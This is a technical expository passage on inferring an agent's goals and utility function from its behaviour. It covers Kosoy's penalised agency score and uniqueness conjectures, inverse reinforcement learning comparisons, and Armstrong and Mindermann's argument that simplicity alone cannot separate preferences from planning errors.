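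They then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. These detours are mistakes at the task, but they follow a pattern, and a utility function that gave keys some value would predict them better. Neither language-model study applies MEG or the comparison of agents with devices, which could have measured how many bits such a function gains. Arghal and colleagues instead looked inside the model and recovered a rough map of the grid and the approximate position of the goal.

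### Starting from goals that are useful for almost anything

A 2025 proposal defines an agent's intelligence as its tendency to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which are aims, such as getting energy and materials, that help with almost any final goal. This definition doesn't require choosing a utility function at the start. Judging every system by one goal, such as making staples, would rate a machine that fills the world with paperclips as unintelligent. An observer would then compare agents of equal intelligence, and the remaining differences in what they do would be candidates for their goals.

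This could work for systems that don't contain anything like a utility function. A mouse's brain may store only how promising each situation is, which mixes what the mouse wants with what helps it get it. The observer would have to find out which of these values can change without making the mouse less competent. In a maze with one junction and a dead end on each side, the dead ends can have any values, but the junction's value has to equal the higher of the two.

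The proposal doesn't include a formula, and some goals distort the ranking. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible gathers no resources, however well it pursues that goal, and an impatient agent gathers few. The definition is also of little use for single decisions. A system that deliberately gives a wrong answer to one question may be pursuing a goal very well without gaining any resources. The walker's ten turns gain nothing for later use, so this approach would have nothing to measure.

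The result also depends on how the observer describes the world. Suppose an agent builds quantum computers because they are useful, and the observer knows only Newtonian physics. The observer would see a strong preference for very particular arrangements of matter and mistake a means for a final goal.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on such choices. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it observes. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a commitment that the observer makes independently, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

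An observer can draw the boundary of a person using a stick to include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer puts into the causal model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives an example in which an earlier algorithm finds an agent in one model of a mouse and none in another, although the two models are essentially the same. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, so the observer needs a principle for ruling out trivial goals. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

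The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise holds that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. The claim is easy to confirm for the measures in this field. If the walker is also allowed to stand still at each fork, the MEG of ten right turns rises by as much as the agency score with a uniform baseline.

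Some answers are still better than others. The walker who always turns right has a much higher agency score for liking right turns than for liking left turns, whether there are two possible actions or three. A conclusion that holds in all reasonable frames is more trustworthy than a score calculated in only one. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, but don't say how to make that comparison.

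### A device that imitates an agent

Suppose a device contains an enormous table with the move a strong chess player would make in every position. It doesn't plan, but it has the same policy as the player. Most measures give the two the same score, because they depend only on behaviour. Kosoy and Appel's score for source code is an exception.

| Measure | What it takes as given | What it returns | How it treats the imitating device |
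|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised agency score | A policy, a prior, a baseline distribution and a reference machine | A number of bits for each candidate utility function | Same score as the player |
| Probability of being an agent rather than a device | A record of behaviour, a model of the environment, priors over devices and goals, and a model of mistakes | A probability of agency and a probability for each goal | An agent, if wanting to win explains the moves more simply than the table does |
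| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | A policy or record, access to the environment, and a utility function or target variables | A number of bits, and the best-fitting utility function in the class | Same score as the player |
| Use of available abilities | A known task and estimates of the system's abilities | A fraction of the performance within reach | Same score, if it also imitates the player when the observer tests its abilities |
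| Success at instrumental goals | A list of goals that are useful for almost anything | A rough ranking of intelligence, with remaining differences as candidate goals | As intelligent as the player, if it gains as much |

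## Recovering a utility function from agency scores

An observer can use Kosoy's penalised agency score for goal inference by calculating it for many utility functions and comparing the results. The observer needs the system's policy, a prior, a baseline distribution, a reference machine and a list of candidate utility functions. The steps for each candidate are:

1. Calculate the policy's expected utility.
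2. Find the probability that a policy drawn from the baseline does at least as well, and convert it to bits.
3. Subtract the description length of the utility function.
4. Raise 2 to the power of the result to get the candidate's weight.

Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights gives probabilities. The table shows the results for the walker who turns right at every fork except the fourth, with a uniform baseline and assumed description lengths.

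| Candidate goal | Agency score | Description length | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of right turns | 6.54 | 4 | 5.82 | 57.4% |
| Exactly this route | 10 | 8 | 4.00 | 39.5% |
| Indifference (a constant function) | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Number of left turns | 0.001 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.6% |

An AI system walking on this person's behalf could choose the route with the highest average utility across the candidate utility functions. It first has to put these functions on a common scale, because rescaling a function doesn't change its score. Kosoy uses functions with values between 0 and 1. If each right turn is worth 0.1, so that ten are worth 1, then leaving out the constant function, the walker's own route has an average utility of 0.91 and turning right every time has 0.57.

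The system would therefore repeat the left turn, although it assigns a higher probability to right turns being the goal. Correcting the turn gains a tenth of the maximum if the walker's goal is right turns, but loses everything if the goal is this exact route. The system would correct it only if the exact route took nearly 11 bits to describe instead of 8.

### Knowing the whole policy

The first step requires the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arose. An observer who sees a thermostat switch the heating on each day for ten cold days cannot tell whether it does so only when it is cold or regardless of the temperature.

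Suppose the baseline contains only the four policies that respond to the latest reading, and cold and warm readings are equally likely. The first policy then scores 2 bits for matching the weather, and the second scores 2 bits for producing heat, because each is the best of the four at its goal. Observing the system on one warm day would show which of the two it follows.

Infinitely many programs could have produced the observed behaviour. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy about her 2022 protocol, describes a rule in which the observer picks the one with the highest penalised agency score. If "as much heat as possible" is shorter to describe than "heat when it is cold", the rule picks the policy that always heats. The rule may pick a policy the system doesn't have, because it favours the one that would make the system look most purposeful.

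A 2022 adaptation of the protocol averages over policies instead. The AI system has a predictive model of the world that assigns probabilities to the policies a person might have. The model can draw on psychology and neuroscience as well as the person's actions. For example, an observer who knows how thermostats work would assign a low probability to the policy that always heats, even after ten cold days.

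Kosoy discusses the same gap in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She proposes looking for the program that the person's brain is running, using a test from her theory of agents inside the world that checks whether a given program is running. That program determines an action for every situation, so finding it would give the whole policy.

The observer then has to decide where to draw the boundary between the person and their environment. The inputs and outputs could be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical signals at the surface of the brain, and the inner monologue might count as an input or an output. Kosoy hopes that a measure such as ADAM would settle this by showing which sequences of computations are agents, but she doesn't know what the result would be for humans.

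A reader of another summary pointed out that an AI system can know past actions only through traces, such as photographs, which someone could destroy or fake. Someone replied that this is one way for the system to have a wrong model of the world. The utility function it infers would then be only as accurate as that model.

### The ten turns under different methods

Inverse reinforcement learning can use the same record of nine right turns. To compare the methods, suppose the observer considers only three goals and initially treats them as equally likely.

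| Goal | Probability from agency scores | Probability under noisy rationality, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likes right turns | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Doesn't care | 1.05% | 5.7% |
| Likes left turns | 1.05% | 0.03% |

Both methods favour right turns, but they treat the opposite goal differently. An agency score can't fall below 0, so acting against a goal scores no lower than ignoring it. The score therefore distinguishes dislike from indifference only if the observer also scores the opposite goal. Under noisy rationality, a walker who likes left turns would be about 180 times less likely to produce this record than one who doesn't care which way they turn. In the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, the opposite goal is just a negative weight on the number of right turns.

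The methods also connect goals to actions differently. Unlike noisy rationality, the agency weights include no explicit hypothesis about how a system makes mistakes. The researchers who adapted Kosoy's protocol supplied one. They assume the observer already knows that the person is competent, so that each extra bit of agency score doubles the likelihood of a goal. Combining this likelihood with a simplicity prior over goals gives Kosoy's weights by Bayes' rule. They note that a realistic likelihood would rise and then fall as the score increases, because people are intelligent but imperfect. They also doubt that a bit of competence should offset exactly one bit of complexity.

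The weights also give a model of behaviour, in which each route's probability is proportional to its baseline probability divided by the baseline probability of doing at least as well. An agent that likes right turns would then turn right all ten times in 21% of cases and average 7.6 right turns.

Under this model, the table of four candidates needs a correction, because the probabilities of all routes must sum to 1 for each goal. Uncorrected, they sum to 4.76 for the number of right turns and 2 for the exact route. Dividing by these totals reverses the ranking, giving the exact route 57% and right turns 35%. With a uniform baseline, the correction is at most about 3 bits for ten forks or 10 bits for a thousand, so it matters only when two goals are nearly tied.

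Assuming a fixed rate of mistakes makes contrived goals less probable. If β is 2.2, a walker errs at one fork in ten whatever the goal, so a walker who wanted this exact route would follow it perfectly only 35% of the time. Combined with the description lengths from the first table, this gives right turns a probability of 64% and the exact route 36%, if these are the only two candidates. If the observer instead fits β separately to each goal, the exact route explains the walk without any mistakes, and its probability rises to 62%.

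In inverse reinforcement learning, situations the observer never saw don't affect the likelihood. After ten cold days, the two goals for the thermostat explain the observations equally well, so their relative probabilities are the same as in the observer's prior. The agency score can't ignore the unseen warm days, because calculating it for either goal requires specifying what the thermostat does on them.

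It is also harder to compute. Estimating the score by drawing random policies takes about 93 draws to find one that matches nine right turns out of ten, and about 10¹⁷ to find one that matches ninety out of a hundred. In this example, one can count routes instead, but nobody has a similar shortcut for a chess player. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the random policies, though it usually has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considers. The project that adapted Kosoy's protocol implemented only a toy version, with very few utility functions, policies and environments.

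### What counts as success

An observer might want to identify the utility function up to rescaling, to find the best policy under it, or only to act in a way that loses little expected utility. Identifying the function is the most demanding aim. An observer who knows both the function and the prior can in principle find the best policy, and following that policy loses no expected utility.

The reverse doesn't hold, because "always right" and "number of right turns" are different utility functions with the same best policy. If the walker wants as many right turns as possible but the observer infers that it wants an exact route with one left turn, the observer has the wrong function and the wrong policy, yet that policy loses only a tenth of the maximum utility. The opposite mistake loses all of it, since turning right at every fork gives no utility to a walker who wants the exact route.

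Kosoy wants to act well by the unknown utility function without necessarily identifying it. She explained this in 2020 in reply to a critic's objection that two utility functions can share an optimal policy. She added that the problem is trivial if the observed policy is already optimal, since one can copy it. She hopes to start from a policy that is optimal for an agent with limited computing power and find one that is optimal for an agent with more.

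Matching an agent's performance is a more modest aim than recovering its utility function. Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, note that common imitation methods match or exceed a demonstrator's expected performance without knowing the reward function. They object that these methods don't learn to support different kinds of demonstrations, and compare whole distributions of reward instead of averages.

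Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a difficulty with inferring an agent's utility function in order to pursue it better than the agent does. Presumably one can infer the function perfectly only as the agency score goes to infinity, but in that limit the agent is already optimal. At any finite score, errors in the inferred function might cancel the gain from pursuing it better. A system that imitates the agent this way therefore needs some advantage that the agent lacked.

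One option is to give the imitator more actions or observations. Another is to let it act alongside the original. Kosoy finds both somewhat disappointing because she wants the AI system to think better, not only to perceive and act better. She prefers to give it faster computing hardware, or hardware that can run computations the original couldn't.

When the imitator has actions the original lacks, knowing the original's best policy is no longer enough. Suppose the imitator can also climb over the hedge at each fork. Two utility functions that agree on every route of left and right turns may disagree about climbing, and nothing the walker could do would show which is correct.

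### The uniqueness conjecture of 2020

Kosoy conjectured in 2020 that intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. In her formal version, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g for a utility function U and a prior ζ, and also for a second pair, Ũ and ζ̃. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, if g is large enough, the best policy for the second pair achieves expected utility within ε of the maximum under the first pair. How large g must be may depend on U, ζ and ε, but not on the second pair.

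The conjecture would allow several utility functions to fit, as long as acting on any one of them is nearly as good as acting on the others, so the critic's objection does not apply to it.

Part of the idea is sound. For any U and ζ, some finite automaton with a finite resource cost comes within ε of the highest possible expected utility. A policy whose intelligence exceeds that cost must do better than the automaton, so it is also within ε of the optimum. But the intelligence required depends on the goal, and the conjecture fixes g before the second goal is chosen.

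Kosoy soon wrote that she thought the formal statement was false, though an alternative might work. She didn't explain why she thought it was false, but an example shows how it can fail. Suppose a system must choose at the start between playing an endless game and making one attempt to open a safe. The safe's n-bit code is the solution to a puzzle that is easy to state and check but can be solved only by trying every possibility.

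One utility function depends only on the game, while another gives the game 1% of the weight and opening the safe 99%. A superb player who ignores the safe has high intelligence relative to both. This holds for the second function because a competitor can match the player only by playing as well or by finding the code, which takes about n more bits of resources. Yet the best policy for the second function opens the safe and never plays, so it is worthless under the first.

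For any g, a long enough code makes the player's intelligence for the second function greater than g. The example assumes that such puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe. It implies that an observer may be unable to tell a system that doesn't want something from one that wants it above all else but can't get it.

### The 2023 version

Direction 17.5 of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes up the question again with a simpler set-up. Kosoy fixes the simplicity prior of one machine and searches only over utility functions. The candidates for a policy's goal are those that attain the highest value, or nearly the highest, of

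min K(π′) − K(U),

where the minimum is over policies π′ that do at least as well as π by U. Contrived utility functions typically fail this test. Changing the machine that measures description lengths changes the result by at most a constant, but only if the prior stays the same.

She then considers the extreme case in which the score is infinite and the policy is AIXI for some computable utility function. She doesn't expect U to be unique up to rescaling even in this case, because a walker on an endless path who gets a tiny extra reward at the first fork may behave as before. But she thinks the long-run rewards might be unique.

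She calls two utility functions *locally equivalent* if every infinite history has a finite beginning such that, for all histories that share it, one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple and the constant may differ between beginnings. She conjectured that two computable utility functions are locally equivalent if the same policy is AIXI for both.

A reader asked what would happen if one slightly changed a utility function in situations the optimal policy never reaches. For example, if an odd position in Go were worth −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy answered that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", because one can take any utility function and set it to 0 for all histories that follow an action the policy never takes.

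For example, suppose a walker on an endless path turns left or right at each fork. Let U₁ be the discounted number of right turns, and let U₂ be the same except that every route starting with a left turn is worth 0. Always turning right is optimal for both. But U₂ is constant among routes that start with a left turn and U₁ isn't, so neither is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If someone pushed the walker left at the first fork, a walker with U₁ would still prefer right turns, while one with U₂ would no longer care which way it turned.

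### Repairs and a second counterexample

Kosoy suggested four ways to repair the conjecture:

- Let the utility function depend only on observations, not on actions.
- Use instrumental reward functions, which depend roughly on how the environment would respond to future actions, not on the record of past ones.
- Claim only that the two functions agree on histories that the policy can produce.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions that it would never take.

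She saw problems with two of them. Agreement on the policy's own histories might not be enough for superimitation, because an imitator that does better will reach histories the original didn't. She also didn't know how to extend the requirement of optimality after every action to policies with finite scores.

Another reader showed that the conjecture still fails when the utility function is restricted to observations. This restriction is a natural response to the first counterexample because the simplicity prior gives every finite sequence of observations some probability whatever the agent does, so no region of histories is completely out of the policy's reach.

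Suppose an agent has two buttons and a lamp that shows green or red after each press. Let k be the number of green lights before the first red one. Consider two utility functions, 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, which both equal 1 if the lamp stays green forever. Suppose the prior gives probability 3/4 to an environment in which the left button always produces green and the right button always produces red.

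After n green lights, pressing the left button has an expected utility of at least 1 − 0.625 · 2⁻ⁿ under the first function, and pressing the right button has at most 1 − 0.75 · 2⁻ⁿ. Under the second function, the corresponding bounds are 1 − 0.5 · 3⁻ⁿ and 1 − 0.75 · 3⁻ⁿ. Always pressing the left button is the best policy under both functions. But the functions are not locally equivalent near the history in which the lamp is always green. Local equivalence there would require a single number α with 2⁻ⁿ = α · 3⁻ⁿ for all large n. This equation gives α = 1.5ⁿ, which changes with n.

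The two functions imply different attitudes to risk. Suppose the agent could choose between exactly two green lights for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of endless green and a 40% chance of only one green light. The first function assigns 0.75 to the certain option and 0.8 to the gamble, while the second assigns them 0.89 and 0.87. The agent's behaviour doesn't show which function it has because its choices never depend on such a gamble.

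*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* studies this problem within inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods in that field assume that the agent is risk-neutral, but this model represents the agent's attitude to risk with a utility function that the observer has to learn. Demonstrations only partly identify this function, and observing the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity.

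The reader's example doesn't refute the conjecture for infinite scores, which were the ones that interested Kosoy. Always pressing the left button is a very simple policy, so its score is small. The reader suspected that the problem remains for infinite scores but found it hard to construct an example, because the policy would have to be uncomputable.

Kosoy has since added a note to the 2023 article saying that the conjecture is false as stated and that other versions might be true. No version seems to have a published proof. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an application for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy says her group is building the theory and describes superimitation as one candidate for a protocol based on it.

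### Trading beliefs for desires

Direction 17.5 fixes the prior, which leaves out a further ambiguity. Expected utility depends only on the product of each history's probability and its utility, so doubling the probability and halving the utility leaves expected utility unchanged. An observer who has to infer both therefore can't separate them by watching the agent's choices.

The coin player from the beginning is an example. Ada thinks it equally likely that both coins are fair or that both always land heads, and a right guess is worth 1 to her. Ben is sure that both coins are fair, and a right guess is worth 0.5 to him if the number of heads is 0 or 1, and 2.5 if it is 2.

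| First guess | Ada's probability × utility | Ben's probability × utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 | 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| 1 | 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 | 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 5/8 × 1 = 0.625 | 1/4 × 2.5 = 0.625 |

In the first round, Ada and Ben rank all guesses the same way and would also make the same mistakes if they were noisily rational. Kosoy therefore recovers only the product of prior and utility, which she calls the *utility measure*. This product is enough to rank all policies that respond to the same observations and choose among the same actions.

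The product isn't enough for a helper with better information. If the helper has examined the coins and found them fair, it should guess 1 for Ada, who was only mistaken about the coins, but still guess 2 for Ben. An AI system that knew only the product couldn't tell which guess to make, although better information is one of the main reasons to want its help.

The longer the game lasts, the more Ben's utilities must differ from Ada's to make up for the difference in their priors. After ten rounds in which both coins landed heads, Ada's prior gives the record a probability of about one half, and Ben's gives it about one in a million. To go on behaving like Ada, Ben would have to value a right guess after that record about half a million times as much as she does. With a discount factor of 0.95, the utility he must attach to a right guess grows by a factor of about 3.8 with each further round,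 so no bounded utility function can make him behave like Ada throughout an endless game.

A complexity penalty helps for the same reason. Ben's utility function has to contain Ada's beliefs about the coins, so it takes longer to describe than hers. ADAM would therefore tend to favour Ada's explanation if the two fit equally well. But the penalty can only favour the simpler pair, so someone who really has a special liking for the number 2 would look like a person with a mistaken belief if that belief were shorter to describe.

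An agent's beliefs can also account for much more than one odd guess. Leike and Hutter showed that changing AIXI's reference machine, which sets its prior beliefs, can make it follow almost any computable policy while its reward stays the same. An observer who assumes the wrong machine would try to explain the resulting behaviour by the agent's desires.

Kosoy considers an AI system aligned with its user if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs, updated on any further evidence the system has. This requires the system's prior to resemble the user's. She expects differences between the two priors to be unimportant where the system can learn from its mistakes, because evidence then corrects a bad prior. Where some mistakes are irreversible, she thinks the differences do matter, "but perhaps not critically", and suggests that the protocol might have to rely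 more on the prior it infers for the user.

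## The argument that behaviour cannot reveal preferences

Every method of goal inference so far assumes some connection between what a system wants and what it does. Noisy rationality assumes that serious mistakes are rare, and Kosoy's score favours goals that a system achieves better than random policies do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude that without any such assumption, an observer could learn nothing about a person's preferences, even if the observer knew what the person would do in every situation and preferred simple explanations to complicated ones.

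The argument is that a person's behaviour comes from both a reward function and a way of turning it into actions. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable way of acting on it. A preference for simplicity doesn't pick out the combination people would consider reasonable, so the observer needs assumptions that the data can't supply.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model the way a person acts as a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner therefore includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. In their setup, a reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and policies are deterministic. A *planner–reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π and the environment completely, so watching the person for longer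 would add nothing.

For example, the walker who turns right at every fork except the fourth may like right turns and choose the best option everywhere but at the fourth fork. Or the walker may like left turns and choose the worst option everywhere but at the fourth fork. Moving the walls of a maze, which could teach Amin and Singh's experimenter more about an optimal agent, doesn't help here because both explanations give the same predictions for every layout.

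Theorem 1 generalises the example. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function. The theorem's other claim is that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy. This is true by definition. Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial, but the theorem implies that someone who knows a policy and allows every planner can't rule out any reward function.

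### The cost of not knowing

An observer who can't identify the reward function might still look for a policy that does fairly well by all of them. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for the same reward function. In 2017, Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues studied agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward. They proved that every policy π satisfies

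max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to goal inference. Whatever a helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward function under which some policy has regret M. The reversed function −R is also a candidate. A policy that earns V under R earns −V under −R, so its regrets under the two functions add up to the difference between the highest and lowest rewards possible under R. That difference is M, so every policy has a regret of at least M/2 under R or −R.

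In the ten-turn example, suppose each turn is worth between −1 and 1. A helper who takes the disliked turn every time can lose 20 compared with the best route. A helper who tosses a coin at every fork loses at most 10 on average, whatever the walker prefers, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss. If every planner is possible, studying the walker gives the helper no better guarantee than tossing coins.

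The bound describes only the worst case, and it assumes that all reward functions remain candidates. An observer who considers some of them more probable than others could do better on average, but would need some basis for those probabilities.

### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is–ought gap, David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Here the behaviour is what is, and the reward function determines what ought to be. They also state the point in terms of probability. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

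P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), a probability for each planner, the left-hand side is undefined. If an observer considers every planner exactly as probable as its opposite, the walker's ten turns are as likely under a liking for left turns as under a liking for right turns, and no record will change the observer's mind.

The comparison is a little loose, because "the mouse wants cheese" sounds like a fact about the mouse, not a claim about what ought to happen. It fits better when a helper uses the reward function to correct someone, because deciding which of the person's actions were mistakes means judging what the person should have done.

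### Three degenerate pairs and a negated one

No-free-lunch results usually disappear when simple hypotheses get more weight than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this one doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by its description length, and build three *degenerate* pairs out of the policy π:

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward, and the reward is 0 everywhere. The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
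- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. This reward function is a contrived one.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other.

All three degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function gives π, so π is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. Each degenerate pair needs only π and a few extra instructions, such as a loop that finds the highest reward, so it is at most slightly longer than π.

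The meaning of "slightly" depends on the reference machine, and a machine could be designed to favour any chosen pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such machines by calling a machine reasonable only if converting any compatible pair into a degenerate or negated one adds at most c bits, for some small c. This definition assumes much of the conclusion, but the assumption is modest, because the conversions take a few lines in any ordinary programming language.

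The reasonable pair (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is. Reversing both signs takes a few bits at most, so the two pairs have about the same description length. An observer guided by simplicity alone therefore can't tell whether people choose what they like or always choose what they hate.

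### Is the reasonable pair complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They argue that reasonable pairs are much longer than the degenerate ones. Their argument starts from the anchoring bias, the influence of irrelevant numbers on people's estimates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible. One can calculate from the pair how far each of a person's decisions falls short of the best one. This calculation is trivial for a degenerate pair, because the shortfall is the same at every step.

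Armstrong and Mindermann think the policy doesn't already contain most of this information, because judgements about rationality vary so much. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which answer to the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles, was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions affects the values people report. Specifying one reasonable pair would therefore require specifying whose judgement it reflects, and when. They add that thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

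One critic objected that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from finding the laws of nature. Physicists look for laws and initial conditions that together produce everything that happens. An empty universe with a law that lists every event would also do this, and the description of that pair is nearly as short as any other. Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy, and that simplicity works well for prediction. Dividing a known policy into goals and errors is a separate step that does not improve predictions.

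The critic also pointed out that a pair's complexity is a problem only if it exceeds that of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If human brains combine goals with ways of pursuing them, that shortest program may contain the reasonable pair. Armstrong replied that the pair determines both the policy and a long list of mistakes. It must therefore contain more information than the policy, unless some simple rule derives the mistakes from the policy, and nobody has found such a rule. This is evidence, not proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim as a conjecture. Their argument doesn't depend on it, because the negated pair is about as simple as the reasonable one in either case.

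### Counting computing time

The greedy pair looks inefficient, because the planner has to evaluate every possible action to find the rewarded one, and each evaluation runs π again. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that also count running time, which might exclude such pairs. Both start with the total length of the programs for the planner and the reward function. One adds the logarithm of the time the programs take to produce the policy, and the other adds the time itself.

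Neither excludes the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner doesn't use its reward function, so it runs as fast as π. For the greedy pair, they let the planner inspect the program that computes the reward. If the program has the form "run π and compare", the planner skips the comparison, runs π once and returns its output. They only sketch the proof, but it seems sound.

They also reject limits on how complexity is divided between the planner and the reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex could still allow a mixed pair, which uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest. Such a pair could describe a mouse as acting from habit by day and as wanting to do exactly what it does at night.

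### Kosoy's reply

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy cites this argument but maintains that an observer can ascribe a utility function on the basis of behaviour alone. Her measure does not allow a free choice of planner. It relates every utility function to the policy in the same way, by how hard it is to do as well as the policy according to that function. Theorem 1 remains true, but her measure excludes its planner, which ignores the reward function.

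Kosoy also uses simplicity differently from Armstrong and Mindermann. They look for the shortest planner-reward pair that reproduces the policy exactly, whereas she penalises the complexity of the goal but not that of the policy.

The table applies her penalised score to the walker who turns right at every fork except the fourth, with a uniform baseline and the same assumed description lengths as before.

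| Planner | Reward function | Agency score | Description length | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best turn, with one lapse | Number of right turns | 6.54 | 4 | 2.54 |
| Takes the worst turn, with one lapse | Number of left turns | 0.001 | 4 | −4.00 |
| Greedy | Exactly this route | 10 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Anti-greedy | Anything but this route | 0 | 8 | −8.00 |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | 0 | 2 | −2.00 |

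All five pairs reproduce the ten turns. Each takes roughly 8 bits to describe in full, because each has to encode the exception at the fourth fork somewhere, so description length can't separate them. The penalised score is negative for the three pairs in which the planner avoids or ignores reward, and positive for the other two.

Charging for computation plays no part in this result. The negated and indifferent pairs fail because the planner is fixed.

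### What still passes

The goal of following exactly this route comes close to ranking first in the table. With the same baseline, it easily ranks first over a thousand turns with mistakes that follow a pattern. Utility functions that differ only in situations the policy avoids also pass, which is why Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture failed as first stated.

A reward and its negation can also explain the same behaviour if the agent's beliefs differ. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it. If his cards are random, the chance of that is 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two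 reward functions are exact opposites, and Alice is rational under both. Armstrong writes in *Poker example* that even questioning her wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

Kosoy's measure can't separate the two explanations on this hand either, because both beliefs are simple. But Alice's policy also covers hands in which she can see Bob's cards. There she will fold against the tens if she wants money, and call if she wants Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in practice we could tell what Alice wants this way, but add that people who do so already rely on many assumptions about other people. If the planner is free to vary, every such observation still fits the opposite reward function, but if it is fixed, as in Kosoy's measure, one revealing hand can be enough to show what Alice wants.

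Preferences that somebody else has imposed are harder to exclude. Suppose the walker turns right at all ten forks when sober and left at all ten when drugged, and has a 1% chance of being drugged. The policy covers both conditions, so there are 2²⁰ possible policies. This one scores 10 bits if the utility function is the number of right turns, because only policies that always turn right when sober do as well. It scores 20 bits if the utility function is "right when sober, left when drugged". The simpler function takes 4 bits to describe, so after subtracting description length, the second function wins if it takes fewer than 14.

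Most people would say that the drug overrode what the walker wants. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss cases like this, from manipulative advertising to brain surgery, and show that under one pair of planner and reward function the change is an override, while under another the person is rational throughout. Kosoy's protocol would learn only from the user's past before the AI system began to influence them, so the system would gain nothing by altering the user. But it infers the program that the user is running, and that program also determines what they would do under the drug.

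### Is agency itself an extra assumption?

Kosoy's reply requires the observer to treat the system as a maximiser with limited resources. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs that no observation can supply about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They claim that inferring preferences requires such assumptions, not that preferences are unknowable.

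There is a good case that Kosoy's assumption of rationality is one the observer has to add. A system that maximises a utility function behaves exactly like one that minimises its negation, so no evidence favours either. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, lists "people are at least weakly rational" as an example of such an added assumption. The observer also has to decide how heavily to penalise computation, because Kosoy's definition refers to "limited resources" without specifying this. Letting an irrelevant number influence a price may be a side effect of a sensible shortcut if thinking uses a lot of resources, but it looks like a mistake or an odd preference if thinking uses few.

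Armstrong and Mindermann considered a related idea, resource rationality, which explains biases as the best use of limited computation. In principle it could redefine many biases as optimal in the environments where humans evolved. They think this is extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that an agent's preferences are an interpretation of the agent, not a fact about the world. People agree about one another's preferences because evolution gave them all similar machinery for empathy. A superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and he thinks it would not be wrong.

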